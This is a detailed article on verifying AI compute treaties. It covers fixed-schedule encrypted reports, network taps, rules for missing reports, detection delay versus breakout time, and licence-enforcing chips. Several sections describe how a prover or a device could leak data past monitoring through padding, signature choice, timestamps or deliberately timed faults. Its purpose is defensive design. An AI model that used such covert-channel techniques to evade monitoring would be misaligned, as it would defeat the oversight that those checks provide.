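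The prover's records would need far more storage than the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing chatbot traffic would require up to 1,260 petabytes of storage, or €22.5 million of disks, but they think better data management could cut this by several orders of magnitude. The taps would be cheap. For a facility with 200,000 chips that cost about $9.3 billion, they estimate that the parts would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. Neither figure includes guards, cameras or inspections.

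### Clocks, repairs and lost messages

A cheap quartz clock can drift by 1.7 seconds a day. The drift depends on temperature, and a busy chip runs hotter than an idle one. A change of one part in a million in the clock's rate shifts an hourly report by 3.6 milliseconds, so an observer who timed the reports precisely might tell busy chips from idle ones. To prevent this, a gateway located away from the chips should release each message according to its own clock.

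The chips then don't need their own accurate clocks. In Cankaya's working paper, the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives, and the taps send no timestamps, although they did in an earlier version of the design. If a timestamp ran to nanoseconds but the prover could check it only to the millisecond, the last six digits could carry about 20 hidden bits. With 2.4 million hourly reports a day, that would add up to 6 megabytes of hidden data daily.

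Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on the failures Meta reported while training Llama 3. At that rate, the example facility would have 48 failures a day. If each repair takes two days, about 96 chips are out of service at any time, so a rule that all 100,000 must report would be broken every hour. The gateway therefore has to fill the missing chips' slots with dummy reports.

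The network will also lose some messages. At a loss rate of 0.1%, 2,400 of the day's reports would not arrive. The chips don't need to resend them immediately, which would create extra traffic, because the next report contains an up-to-date running total. An alarm should stay in every report until the verifier acknowledges it in one of its own scheduled messages. The chips could also send every report twice, with the copy in a later slot. That would take 1.8 megabits per second and, if losses were independent, leave about two missing reports a day.

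Changes to the inventory need more care. If every new chip added a message, an outside observer could track the facility's growth by counting messages. The treaty could reserve 110,000 message slots from the start, which would use 10% more bandwidth, and change the number only on published dates. Both sides would sign each update to the list of chips. When engineers replace a chip's security processor, the old processor's running total has to carry over to the new one. Otherwise a prover could erase the record of a forbidden run by swapping the processors afterwards.

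### Rules for a missing report

The verifier cannot always tell a broken device from a deliberate violation. Cankaya sees a risk in both directions. If the verifier treats every technical fault as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if the prover can always blame a malfunction, the system will not deter it. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on steps that lead to a firm conclusion either way. For the example facility, the rules might be:

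1. One missing report has no consequences if the next one arrives and its running total fits.
2. The verifier counts a silent chip as doing undeclared work at full speed until it reports again or inspectors examine it.
3. If more than 250 chips are silent at once, the prover has a day to explain, and the verifier chooses some of them for inspection.
4. If the whole site goes silent, it switches to a backup line. If that fails too, inspectors travel to the site by a fixed deadline.

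The limit of 250 leaves room for the usual 96 broken chips and two failed racks of 72 chips each. Under the second rule, an honest prover would lose about 69,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.1% of the facility's total. A cheat who kept 250 working chips silent continuously would need 16 years to accumulate the 35 million chip-hours of the example training run.

The same rules would be much too loose for a ban on particular uses of AI. By Cankaya's estimate for a 256-chip pod, 250 silent chips could run a banned model at more than 370,000 tokens per second. To enforce such a ban, the verifier would need a far lower limit, or taps that still captured a chip's traffic when its reports stopped.

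Inspectors have to settle the cases that messages cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. Sampling would keep the work manageable. The prover could store all failed chips, about 1,440 a month, until the next visit. If 5% had secretly gone elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

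An audit of the hashes in Cankaya's design can also be inconclusive. If the prover's data matches a hash but re-running the work gives a different result, the prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the two sides' audit computers disagree, and no result leaves the building in the meantime. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the design that Cankaya reviewed in draft, suggests that a neutral third party's computer could judge such disputes or a human team could visit. Cankaya leaves political negotiators to decide what form an investigation would take.

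### Who controls the filler

Encryption hides the padding from outsiders, but the verifier can read it and would receive any data a device had hidden there. If the verifier built the devices, the 3,764 bytes of padding in each device's hourly report could together carry 9 gigabytes of stolen data a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 16 weeks to leak, or less than two days if the devices reported every minute.

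The prover could insist on padding that contains only zeros, but it would have to check this before encryption, because encrypted zeros look like any other encrypted data. If the verifier's device did the encrypting, the prover would have to trust that the padding was all zeros. The prover could check the padding if it did the encrypting itself, but then it could also read every report, including any alarm.

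Some values, such as encryption keys, must be random. Cankaya and colleagues generate them with a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's.

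The signature is harder to control. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that the operator can rule out leaks because it sees both the hash and the signature. That holds only if each hash has one valid signature. Otherwise the device could leak secrets through its choice of signature, using a subliminal channel like the one Simmons found in the silo scheme. Schemes that tell the device which valid signature to choose may not help, because the prover cannot check that the device complied. Schemes such as BLS, whose signatures can be as short as 48 bytes, allow only one valid signature per message but do not resist quantum computers. ML-DSA resists quantum computers but allows many valid signatures per message. The parties would have to decide whether a subliminal channel or a quantum attack worried them more.

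### A checked report inside a constant-rate tunnel

One answer to the filler problem is to separate the content of a report from its disguise. The steps would be:

1. The verifier's device writes an inner report in a fixed format. Every field has only one correct value, the padding is all zeros, and the signature scheme allows one signature per message.
2. The prover receives a copy, works out the same values from its own records and compares them. It blocks the report if anything differs.
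3. The prover's gateway puts the approved report into the next free slot. If no report is ready, it uses a dummy of zeros with a flag that marks it as one.
4. The gateway encrypts the message and sends it through a tunnel that runs at a constant rate, such as an IP-TFS tunnel.
5. The verifier decrypts the message, discards dummies, and checks the signature, the report number and the link to the previous report.

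The two sides would create the tunnel's key by coin flip and use a counter for any value that has to change with each message. Each message would then have only one possible encrypted form, so neither the verifier's device nor the prover could hide data in it. Otherwise, the prover might use the dummy messages to signal to an accomplice watching the line. Checking would add little delay, because hashes and signatures take far less than a second to verify.

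This works for fields that the prover can recompute, such as hashes, report numbers and totals of operations, but not for readings that come only from a sensor, such as a chip's exact temperature. Cankaya calls such values free variables and suggests removing them, reporting them less often or forcing them into a rigid format. A report could give "within limits" instead of the temperature to three decimal places.

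Cankaya and colleagues published designs in 2026 that contain most of the necessary parts. In these designs, the prover's gateway re-sends the taps' hashes in batches or at random times. It also converts the light signal into an electrical one and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* goes further and recommends a fixed order and fixed intervals. Fixed intervals are better for compliance reports because an observer can average out random delays.

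A gateway run by the prover could alter or drop messages. To catch this, a splitter behind the gateway sends a copy of the gateway's output back to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with the messages it originally sent. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics to tamper with, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. If the gateway also encrypts the messages, the splitter has to sit before encryption, or the verifier's device needs the encryption key. If the prover cut the line, the rules for missing reports would apply.

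Tamper alarms are the weak point. When a report covers a limit on operations, it matters little if the prover can read it, because the prover already knows how much its chips have done. The prover would not already know about an alarm from a tamper sensor, and it would see the alarm before the verifier did. Encrypting the alarm bit would hide the warning from the prover but could leak secrets, even if the whole site sent only one bit at a time. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in 11 days at one bit an hour, or in little more than four hours at one bit a minute.

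Delayed checking would limit the abuse. If the device had to reveal every alarm bit a month later, the prover would find about 128 false alarms for each 256-bit key the device had leaked this way. That might be too late to prevent the theft, but the verifier would know that the prover was sure to discover it.

### The fault budget

A device can also leak information by failing. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, showed that an attacker can learn bits of a secret key only from whether a device gives a correct answer after a temporary fault. Checking the result before releasing it does not prevent this. Cankaya applies the argument to the verifier's devices. If a device deliberately produced a wrong hash, the prover would block it and the verifier would see a gap, so the device could signal 1 with a gap and 0 with a normal message.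 Cankaya's fault budget counts one bit per fault, and the parties investigate any device that exceeds the budget.

One bit per fault is too low a figure if the device can choose when to fail. A device that may fail *k* times in *N* slots can leak up to

log<sub>2</sub>[*N*! / (*k*! × (*N* − *k*)!)] bits.

With one site report an hour and three faults allowed per month, *N* is 720 and at most 26 bits can leak each month, so a 256-bit key would take about ten months to leak. With a report from every chip, a month has 72 million slots, and ordinary failures would use up 1,440 of them. The limit is then about 24,500 bits a month, enough for 95 such keys. Real leaks would be smaller, because genuine faults would garble the message and the chips' devices would have to coordinate. But the difference is a strong reason to prefer one report per site and to set the budget in bits instead of faults.

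Cankaya and colleagues apply similar reasoning to failures that the prover might fake. A prover that cuts off a chatbot's answer at a chosen point among 8,000 tokens can signal 13 bits to an accomplice outside. At the normal failure rate of 200,000 chips, this comes to about 1,000 bits a day. They suggest looking for unusual failure rates and, if that is not enough, having the gateway fake some failures that look the same from outside. The gateway's fake failures would obscure the signal in reports too, but the verifier would have more missing reports to resolve.

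Another option is to have three devices from different manufacturers each produce the same report. The gateway could then forward any correct copy, and no single device could create a gap. The verifier would still have to trust at least one of the devices, and the prover would need to know that the verifier did not control all three.

### What remains untested

Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, and they expect a facility of 100,000 chips to produce roughly 8,000 times as much traffic. Other researchers have built devices that scrub hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but these researchers assumed that one side could trust the hardware. The most advanced device was a reprogrammable network switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would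 probably need a version hardwired into a simpler chip, which does not exist yet.

Some of the gaps are in the reporting system itself. Cankaya has not settled how a device should raise an alarm when the two sides' processors disagree, how to install and power the taps securely, or where the verifier's end of the line should be. The protection against dropped hashes is only a suggestion so far. The taps would sign a value that covers every earlier hash, much as each chip report includes a hash of the one before. The approach also assumes that no radio signal, power cable or other hidden channel bypasses the monitored lines.

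*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a parallel proposal, also offers only a plan for a prototype. It would place a device controlled by the verifier on the communication line, record commitments to the encrypted traffic and limit how much of the output the prover may leave unexplained.

The reporting side could be ready for trials sooner than the taps. Even the slow simulation handled 40 times the traffic that hourly reports would produce, so engineers could test the fixed schedule, the prover's checks and the missing-report rules on ordinary computers. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of the full gateway in a few months. Hostile experts would then have to test it, and a long trial run would be needed to show how often an honest facility sets off the alarms.

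## How much delay the scheme adds to detecting a breakout

The prover's chips keep computing while the verifier waits for the next scheduled evidence. In an hour, the example facility could do about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Under the strictest current treaty proposal, an hour is about a seventh of the time the facility would need to exceed the main limit on training. Under the most permissive proposals, the facility would need more than nine months, so an hour's delay would hardly matter.

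### From the start of a violation to a verdict

Suppose a device takes a measurement every *T* and releases its stored measurements every *H*. If a violation continues once it has begun, and each release includes a measurement taken at the time of release, the first release after the violation starts will contain evidence of it. The verifier then waits *H* at worst and *H*/2 on average.

If measurement and release do not coincide, the violation can run for almost *T* before it is measured, and almost *H* more can pass before that measurement is released, so the worst-case delay is *T* + *H*. Suppose a device measures every day at 00:05 and releases its data every Monday at 00:00. A violation that starts at 00:06 on Sunday first shows up in Monday's measurement, five minutes after the release. The verifier learns of it the following Monday, almost eight days after it started. Moving the measurement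 to 23:55 would cut the worst case to about seven days with no downside.

The report then has to cross the network, the verifier has to evaluate it, and somebody may have to confirm the result:

detection delay ≤ *T* + *H* + transport + evaluation + confirmation.

If a device sends each measurement immediately, *T* + *H* becomes *T*. Transport normally takes less than a second, although losing an hourly report would add another hour. Comparing a running total with a limit also takes almost no time.

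Confirmation is much slower. Under the example rules for missing reports, the prover has a day to explain why too many chips have stopped reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. These two limits total 36 hours, not counting the flight. An hourly reporting interval would add less than 3% to that.

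Politics could add further delay. In the same draft treaty, a council initially made up of the United States and China approves surprise inspections, and its decisions generally need consensus. If that rule covered inspections of the council's own members, a suspected member could delay its own inspection.

### How much the chips can compute in that time

A chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% of that rate, does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second. The facility's 100,000 chips together do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> per second, or 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> an hour, 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> a day and 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> a week.

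*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The table shows how long it would take to reach the limits on total operations.

| Operations | What happens at this limit | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Scher and colleagues require approval and monitoring | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
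| 10<sup>23</sup> | Scher and colleagues ban further training of existing models | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Scher and colleagues ban training | 6.9 hours | 29 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | A second proposal bans training; two others require a licence | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Those two others ban training | 289 days | 79 years |

With daily reports, the facility could perform more than three times the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations before the verifier found out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, which the facility could perform in 21 hours. With weekly reports, it could also pass 10<sup>25</sup> before the verifier found out. If the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, even quarterly reports would arrive before the run reached a third of it.

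These times assume that the whole facility works on one run at a steady speed. A real run would lose some time to setup and crashes, but chips can also work faster by using less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use. An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the example, so on the same assumptions the facility would reach that total in under three hours.

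The two proposals that ban training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations also cap computing speed, one at 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and the other at 10<sup>20</sup>. These caps give the verifier time, because a developer that respected them would need at least 3.2 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations under the first proposal and at least 116 days under the second. But the example facility has a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, ten times the lower cap, so the verifier would also need to detect quickly if the prover exceeded that cap.

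A reporting interval that is short enough now may become too long as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If a treaty lowered a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations at that rate, the time the facility needs to reach it would fall from 2.9 days to 23 hours after one year and to less than eight hours after two.

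This analysis applies only to declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried hard to conceal a facility, nobody could rule out a hidden one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. With 10,000 chips, such a facility would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2.9 days without sending a report. A treaty would therefore gain more from better intelligence than from cutting the reporting interval from an hour to a minute.

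### Setting a limit on the delay

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how late their evidence may arrive. The IAEA starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

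The IAEA's timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material, and therefore how often they need to visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists the goals then in force as one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for these materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

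Cochran says the first goal is longer than the conversion time it should match. The estimate of 7 to 10 days for conversion seems realistic to him, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection within the conversion time would leave no time for diplomacy, for the agency's staff to report to its board, or for the board to report to the UN Security Council. He adds that tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

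For AI chips, the time needed to reach the treaty's limit can take the place of conversion time. To avoid the problem Cochran describes, the parties should subtract the time they need to respond:

longest acceptable detection delay = breakout time − response time.

With a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the example facility's breakout time is 69 hours. If the other parties need two days to respond, 21 hours remain to detect and confirm a breakout. Hourly reports fit easily within that time, but the 36 hours for an explanation and an inspection do not. With a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, the breakout time is under seven hours, and no reporting schedule would leave time for a diplomatic response.

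The parties could vary the interval between sites, as the IAEA varies its goals between materials. A site with 1,000 chips needs 100 times as long as the example facility to do the same amount of computation, so it could report much less often. The interval would reveal the site's rough size to outsiders, but this matters little if the number of chips at each site is public under the treaty. Several sites could also share one training run, which is a greater difficulty. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which splitting a run this way loses little efficiency. Ten facilities like the example could together reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 6.9 hours, so the parties should base the interval on all the chips the prover owns.

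Nobody has settled how long the response to a detected violation would take. Koopmanschap and Barten list that response as a gap in their analysis. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that breakout would be too quick under a treaty that lets AI chips exist, whereas rebuilding the infrastructure from nothing might take a decade or more. They would keep the chips for their benefits, and they expect strong verification and political will to be enough. They would also concentrate the chips in fewer places, partly to make them easier for others to disable.

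Harack and colleagues are more cautious about speed. Even assuming five years of serious work, they say only that states could "maybe" verify agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, where delay matters much less. A one-day delay is less than 2% of the example facility's 61-day training run.

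### When one report is not enough

A running total of operations shows clearly whether a facility has exceeded its limit, but other evidence is noisy. For example, if a treaty let a facility run existing models but not train new ones, the verifier might have to distinguish the two from power readings, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be difficult against a well-resourced state. One unusual reading proves little, so the verifier has to wait until enough of them accumulate.

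In the standard method, the verifier keeps a running score. For each report, it works out how much more likely the reading would be during a violation than during permitted work, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. The verifier resets the score to zero if it goes negative and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold.

Let *A* be the average number of reports between false alarms that the verifier will tolerate, and *I* the average amount that each report adds to the score during a violation. The score has to climb to about ln *A*, so

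reports needed ≈ ln *A* / *I*.

If the noise follows a bell curve and a violation moves the average reading by *d* standard deviations, *I* equals *d*<sup>2</sup>/2. The table allows one false alarm a year, so *A* is 8,760 for hourly reports and 365 for daily ones, which each contain a single reading.

| Shift in the readings (*d*) | Hourly reports | Operations by then | Daily reports | Operations by then |
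|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 hours | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 18 hours | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 days | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 0.5 | 3 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 47 days | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

With a shift of one standard deviation, noise turns a one-hour delay into 18 hours and a one-day delay into 12 days.

Daily reports slow detection mainly because the device measures less often, rather than because it sends less often. Suppose the device still takes a reading every hour and reports the average of the 24 readings once a day. If the errors are independent, averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √24, and *I* rises from 0.5 to 12. One full day of violation is then usually enough for detection, so the verifier knows within about two days instead of 12. The extra readings help much less if the errors are not independent, for instance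 because a heatwave raises every reading for a week.

Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of *A*. One false alarm a year at each of 100 facilities would mean about two a week, which could overwork the verifier's inspectors and frustrate the provers. Cutting that to one a year across all the facilities would lengthen the delay from 18 hours to 27.

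A prover can complete more forbidden operations before detection by running the job more slowly, because a smaller shift in the readings takes longer to distinguish from the noise. At half speed, the shift halves, *I* falls to a quarter, and detection takes four times as long, so the prover completes twice as many operations before the alarm, about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> instead of 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. At a tenth of full speed, detection takes 76 days and the prover completes 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

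The IAEA faces a similar problem and distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, and the agency's timeliness goals are meant to catch this. In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period, and the agency checks the plant's whole material balance to find these. An AI treaty would likewise need quick tests for a sudden breakout and exact totals for a slow one. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe could supply the totals, and delaying those by a week or a month would do little harm.

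### Alarms and status messages

The fastest warning is an alarm that the device sends as soon as it detects a violation. But outsiders and the prover can both recognize an alarm sent outside the schedule. Outsiders might treat even a false alarm as proof of cheating before the verifier has checked it.

A status message avoids most of this delay. The device sends a short, fixed-size message containing an alarm bit every minute, for example, and sends the detailed reports hourly or daily on their own schedule. The tunnel encrypts both, so an outside observer sees the same traffic whether the bit is 0 or 1. The verifier learns of a violation within about a minute of the device detecting it. In a minute the facility can do only 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about a quarter of the lowest treaty limit in the table. Sending one 512-byte message a minute for the whole site takes 68 bits per second.

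For this to work, the device has to evaluate the evidence itself. It could take readings every second, keep the score on site and send only a one-bit verdict. If a flaw in the agreed test caused the device to miss a violation, the bit would stay at 0, so the verifier would still need the detailed reports to detect the violation.

The tunnel starts at the prover's own gateway, so the prover may be able to read the bit. That hardly matters for a limit on operations, but for tamper alarms, hiding the bit still conflicts with preventing leaks.

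Status messages also show quickly when the connection has failed. If the network loses 0.1% of messages independently, two in a row will go missing about once every two years, and three in a row about once in 1,900 years. The verifier could therefore treat three minutes of silence as suspicious. Real losses come in clusters, because a damaged cable stops every message, so false alarms would be more common than once in 1,900 years.

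When the reports stop, the verifier knows that something is wrong but not what. If inspectors then need 12 hours to arrive, the facility can do another 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to break the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. A prover that has decided to break out might therefore cut the line and claim that a digger hit it by accident. Sending status messages every second would not help, because nearly all the delay comes after the verifier has noticed.

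### Measuring at unpredictable times

Some evidence, such as which program a chip has in its memory, comes only as snapshots, and a prover that knows the timetable can evade them. The device can prevent this by taking each snapshot at a random moment but sending it at the fixed time, so the traffic reveals nothing.

If the prover ran a forbidden job for 50 minutes of every hour and paused it around the full hour, snapshots taken on the hour would never catch it. A snapshot at a random moment in each hour would have a 5 in 6 chance of catching it, and the chance of catching it at least once in two hours would be 97%.

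Random snapshots take longer than fixed ones to detect a violation that never pauses. With snapshots taken on the hour and sent immediately, the verifier waits half an hour on average and an hour at most. With one snapshot taken at a random time in each hour and sent at the end of that hour, the average wait is an hour and the longest is almost two, because a violation that begins just after an early snapshot goes unseen until the end of the next hour. The facility could do up to 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations during the longest wait.

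The prover must not notice the snapshot. If copying the memory slowed the chip slightly, the prover could tell that the snapshot had been taken and that it was safe for the rest of the hour. The device could instead make a snapshot equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was, so that there would be no safe time. If it took an average of one snapshot an hour, about 5% of the gaps between snapshots would be longer than three hours. The number of snapshots in each message would also vary. A message padded to hold five would be big enough in all but about one hour in 1,700, and the device could carry any extra snapshots over to the next message.

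A dishonest device might encode secrets in its snapshot times. To prevent this, the two sides could fix each month's timetable with a variant of the coin-flip protocol, in which the device reveals its number only at the end of the month. The prover could then check that the device had kept to the timetable.

### Limits enforced on the chip

If the chip stops at the limit, the verifier's delay matters much less. Petrie and Aarne want their Guarantee Processor to control the accelerator as well as monitor it. They also describe a simpler version that uses modified firmware, in which the accelerator needs a new licence from time to time to keep working and gets one only if auditors have received evidence that it was following the rules.

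Licences limit how much computing a breakout can do. If each licence lasts an hour and the chips report hourly, a violation can go unreported for up to an hour, and the chips can then use up their last licence. The prover therefore gets at most about two hours of computing, or 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If it cuts the line, it gets at most one hour. Cutting the line is then no longer a way to break out, and the inspectors' 12-hour journey matters less. The verifier would have to send its licences in scheduled slots and send a dummy whenever it withholds one, or outsiders would see the refusal.

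The hardware has to withstand a prover that no longer minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for verification, because it deters a state that wants to cheat in secret. A state that breaks out openly would open the enclosure despite leaving evidence. To stop such a state, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker could bypass the rules.

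Mistakes then become expensive, which is why Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in 1,000 years on average, the example facility would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $4.7 million at the chip prices in Cankaya and colleagues' cost estimate.

A prover may also fear that the verifier would withhold licences to gain an advantage. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect the prover but bring back some of the delay, because licences would keep arriving until several governments agreed to stop them. If all of the governments instead had to approve every renewal, any one of them could shut the facility down.

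Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder limit that needs no licences. In one version, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else, which can carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. A group of 128 chips would need 226 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, compared with 6.9 hours for the whole facility, so weekly or even monthly reports would be frequent enough. The prover would have to rewire the building to break out, and cameras or inspectors could see that. The limit would weaken if developers learned to train models over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

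### What the verifier learns from faster verdicts

If the scheme only needs to hide the workload from an outside observer, more frequent reports can remove almost all the delay. A fixed schedule hides the workload equally well at any interval, so moving from hourly to one-minute reports uses some extra bandwidth without revealing more to the observer.

The verifier reads the reports' contents, so it learns more from more frequent reports. Hourly totals give it 720 figures a month for each chip, and one-minute totals give it 43,200. With one-minute totals, it could see to the minute when a run crashed and how long the engineers took to restart it.

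Sending verdicts instead of totals reveals much less if the treaty bans the activity outright, because an honest facility's alarm bit stays at 0 except for false alarms. With one false alarm a year, a year of one-minute verdicts gives the verifier about 20 bits of information, nearly all of it about which minute the false alarm occurred in.

When the treaty permits but monitors an activity, the verdict changes whenever the activity starts or stops. A verdict every minute on whether a large training run is in progress would tell the verifier when each run started and ended to the minute, while a daily verdict would give only the dates. For these activities, a faster warning therefore always reveals more about the prover's work. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would reveal little extra, because a developer would have to submit the code, the data and the planned number of operations before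 any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

Both sides should have to sign any change to the limit that triggers the alarm bit. If the verifier could change the limit alone, it could find out whether the facility was using more than half its capacity, then more than a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten answers would narrow the figure to a range 1/1,024 of capacity wide. This would take ten days with daily verdicts, during which the workload would probably change, but only ten minutes with one-minute verdicts.

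The prover can also delay disclosing its records without delaying the compliance result. It could send status messages every minute and hashes of its records every hour, then disclose the records themselves a month later, much as a mailbox declaration separates commitment from disclosure. If there were an alarm, the verifier would be entitled to see that day's records immediately. With one false alarm a year, an honest prover would have to disclose only one day's records early.
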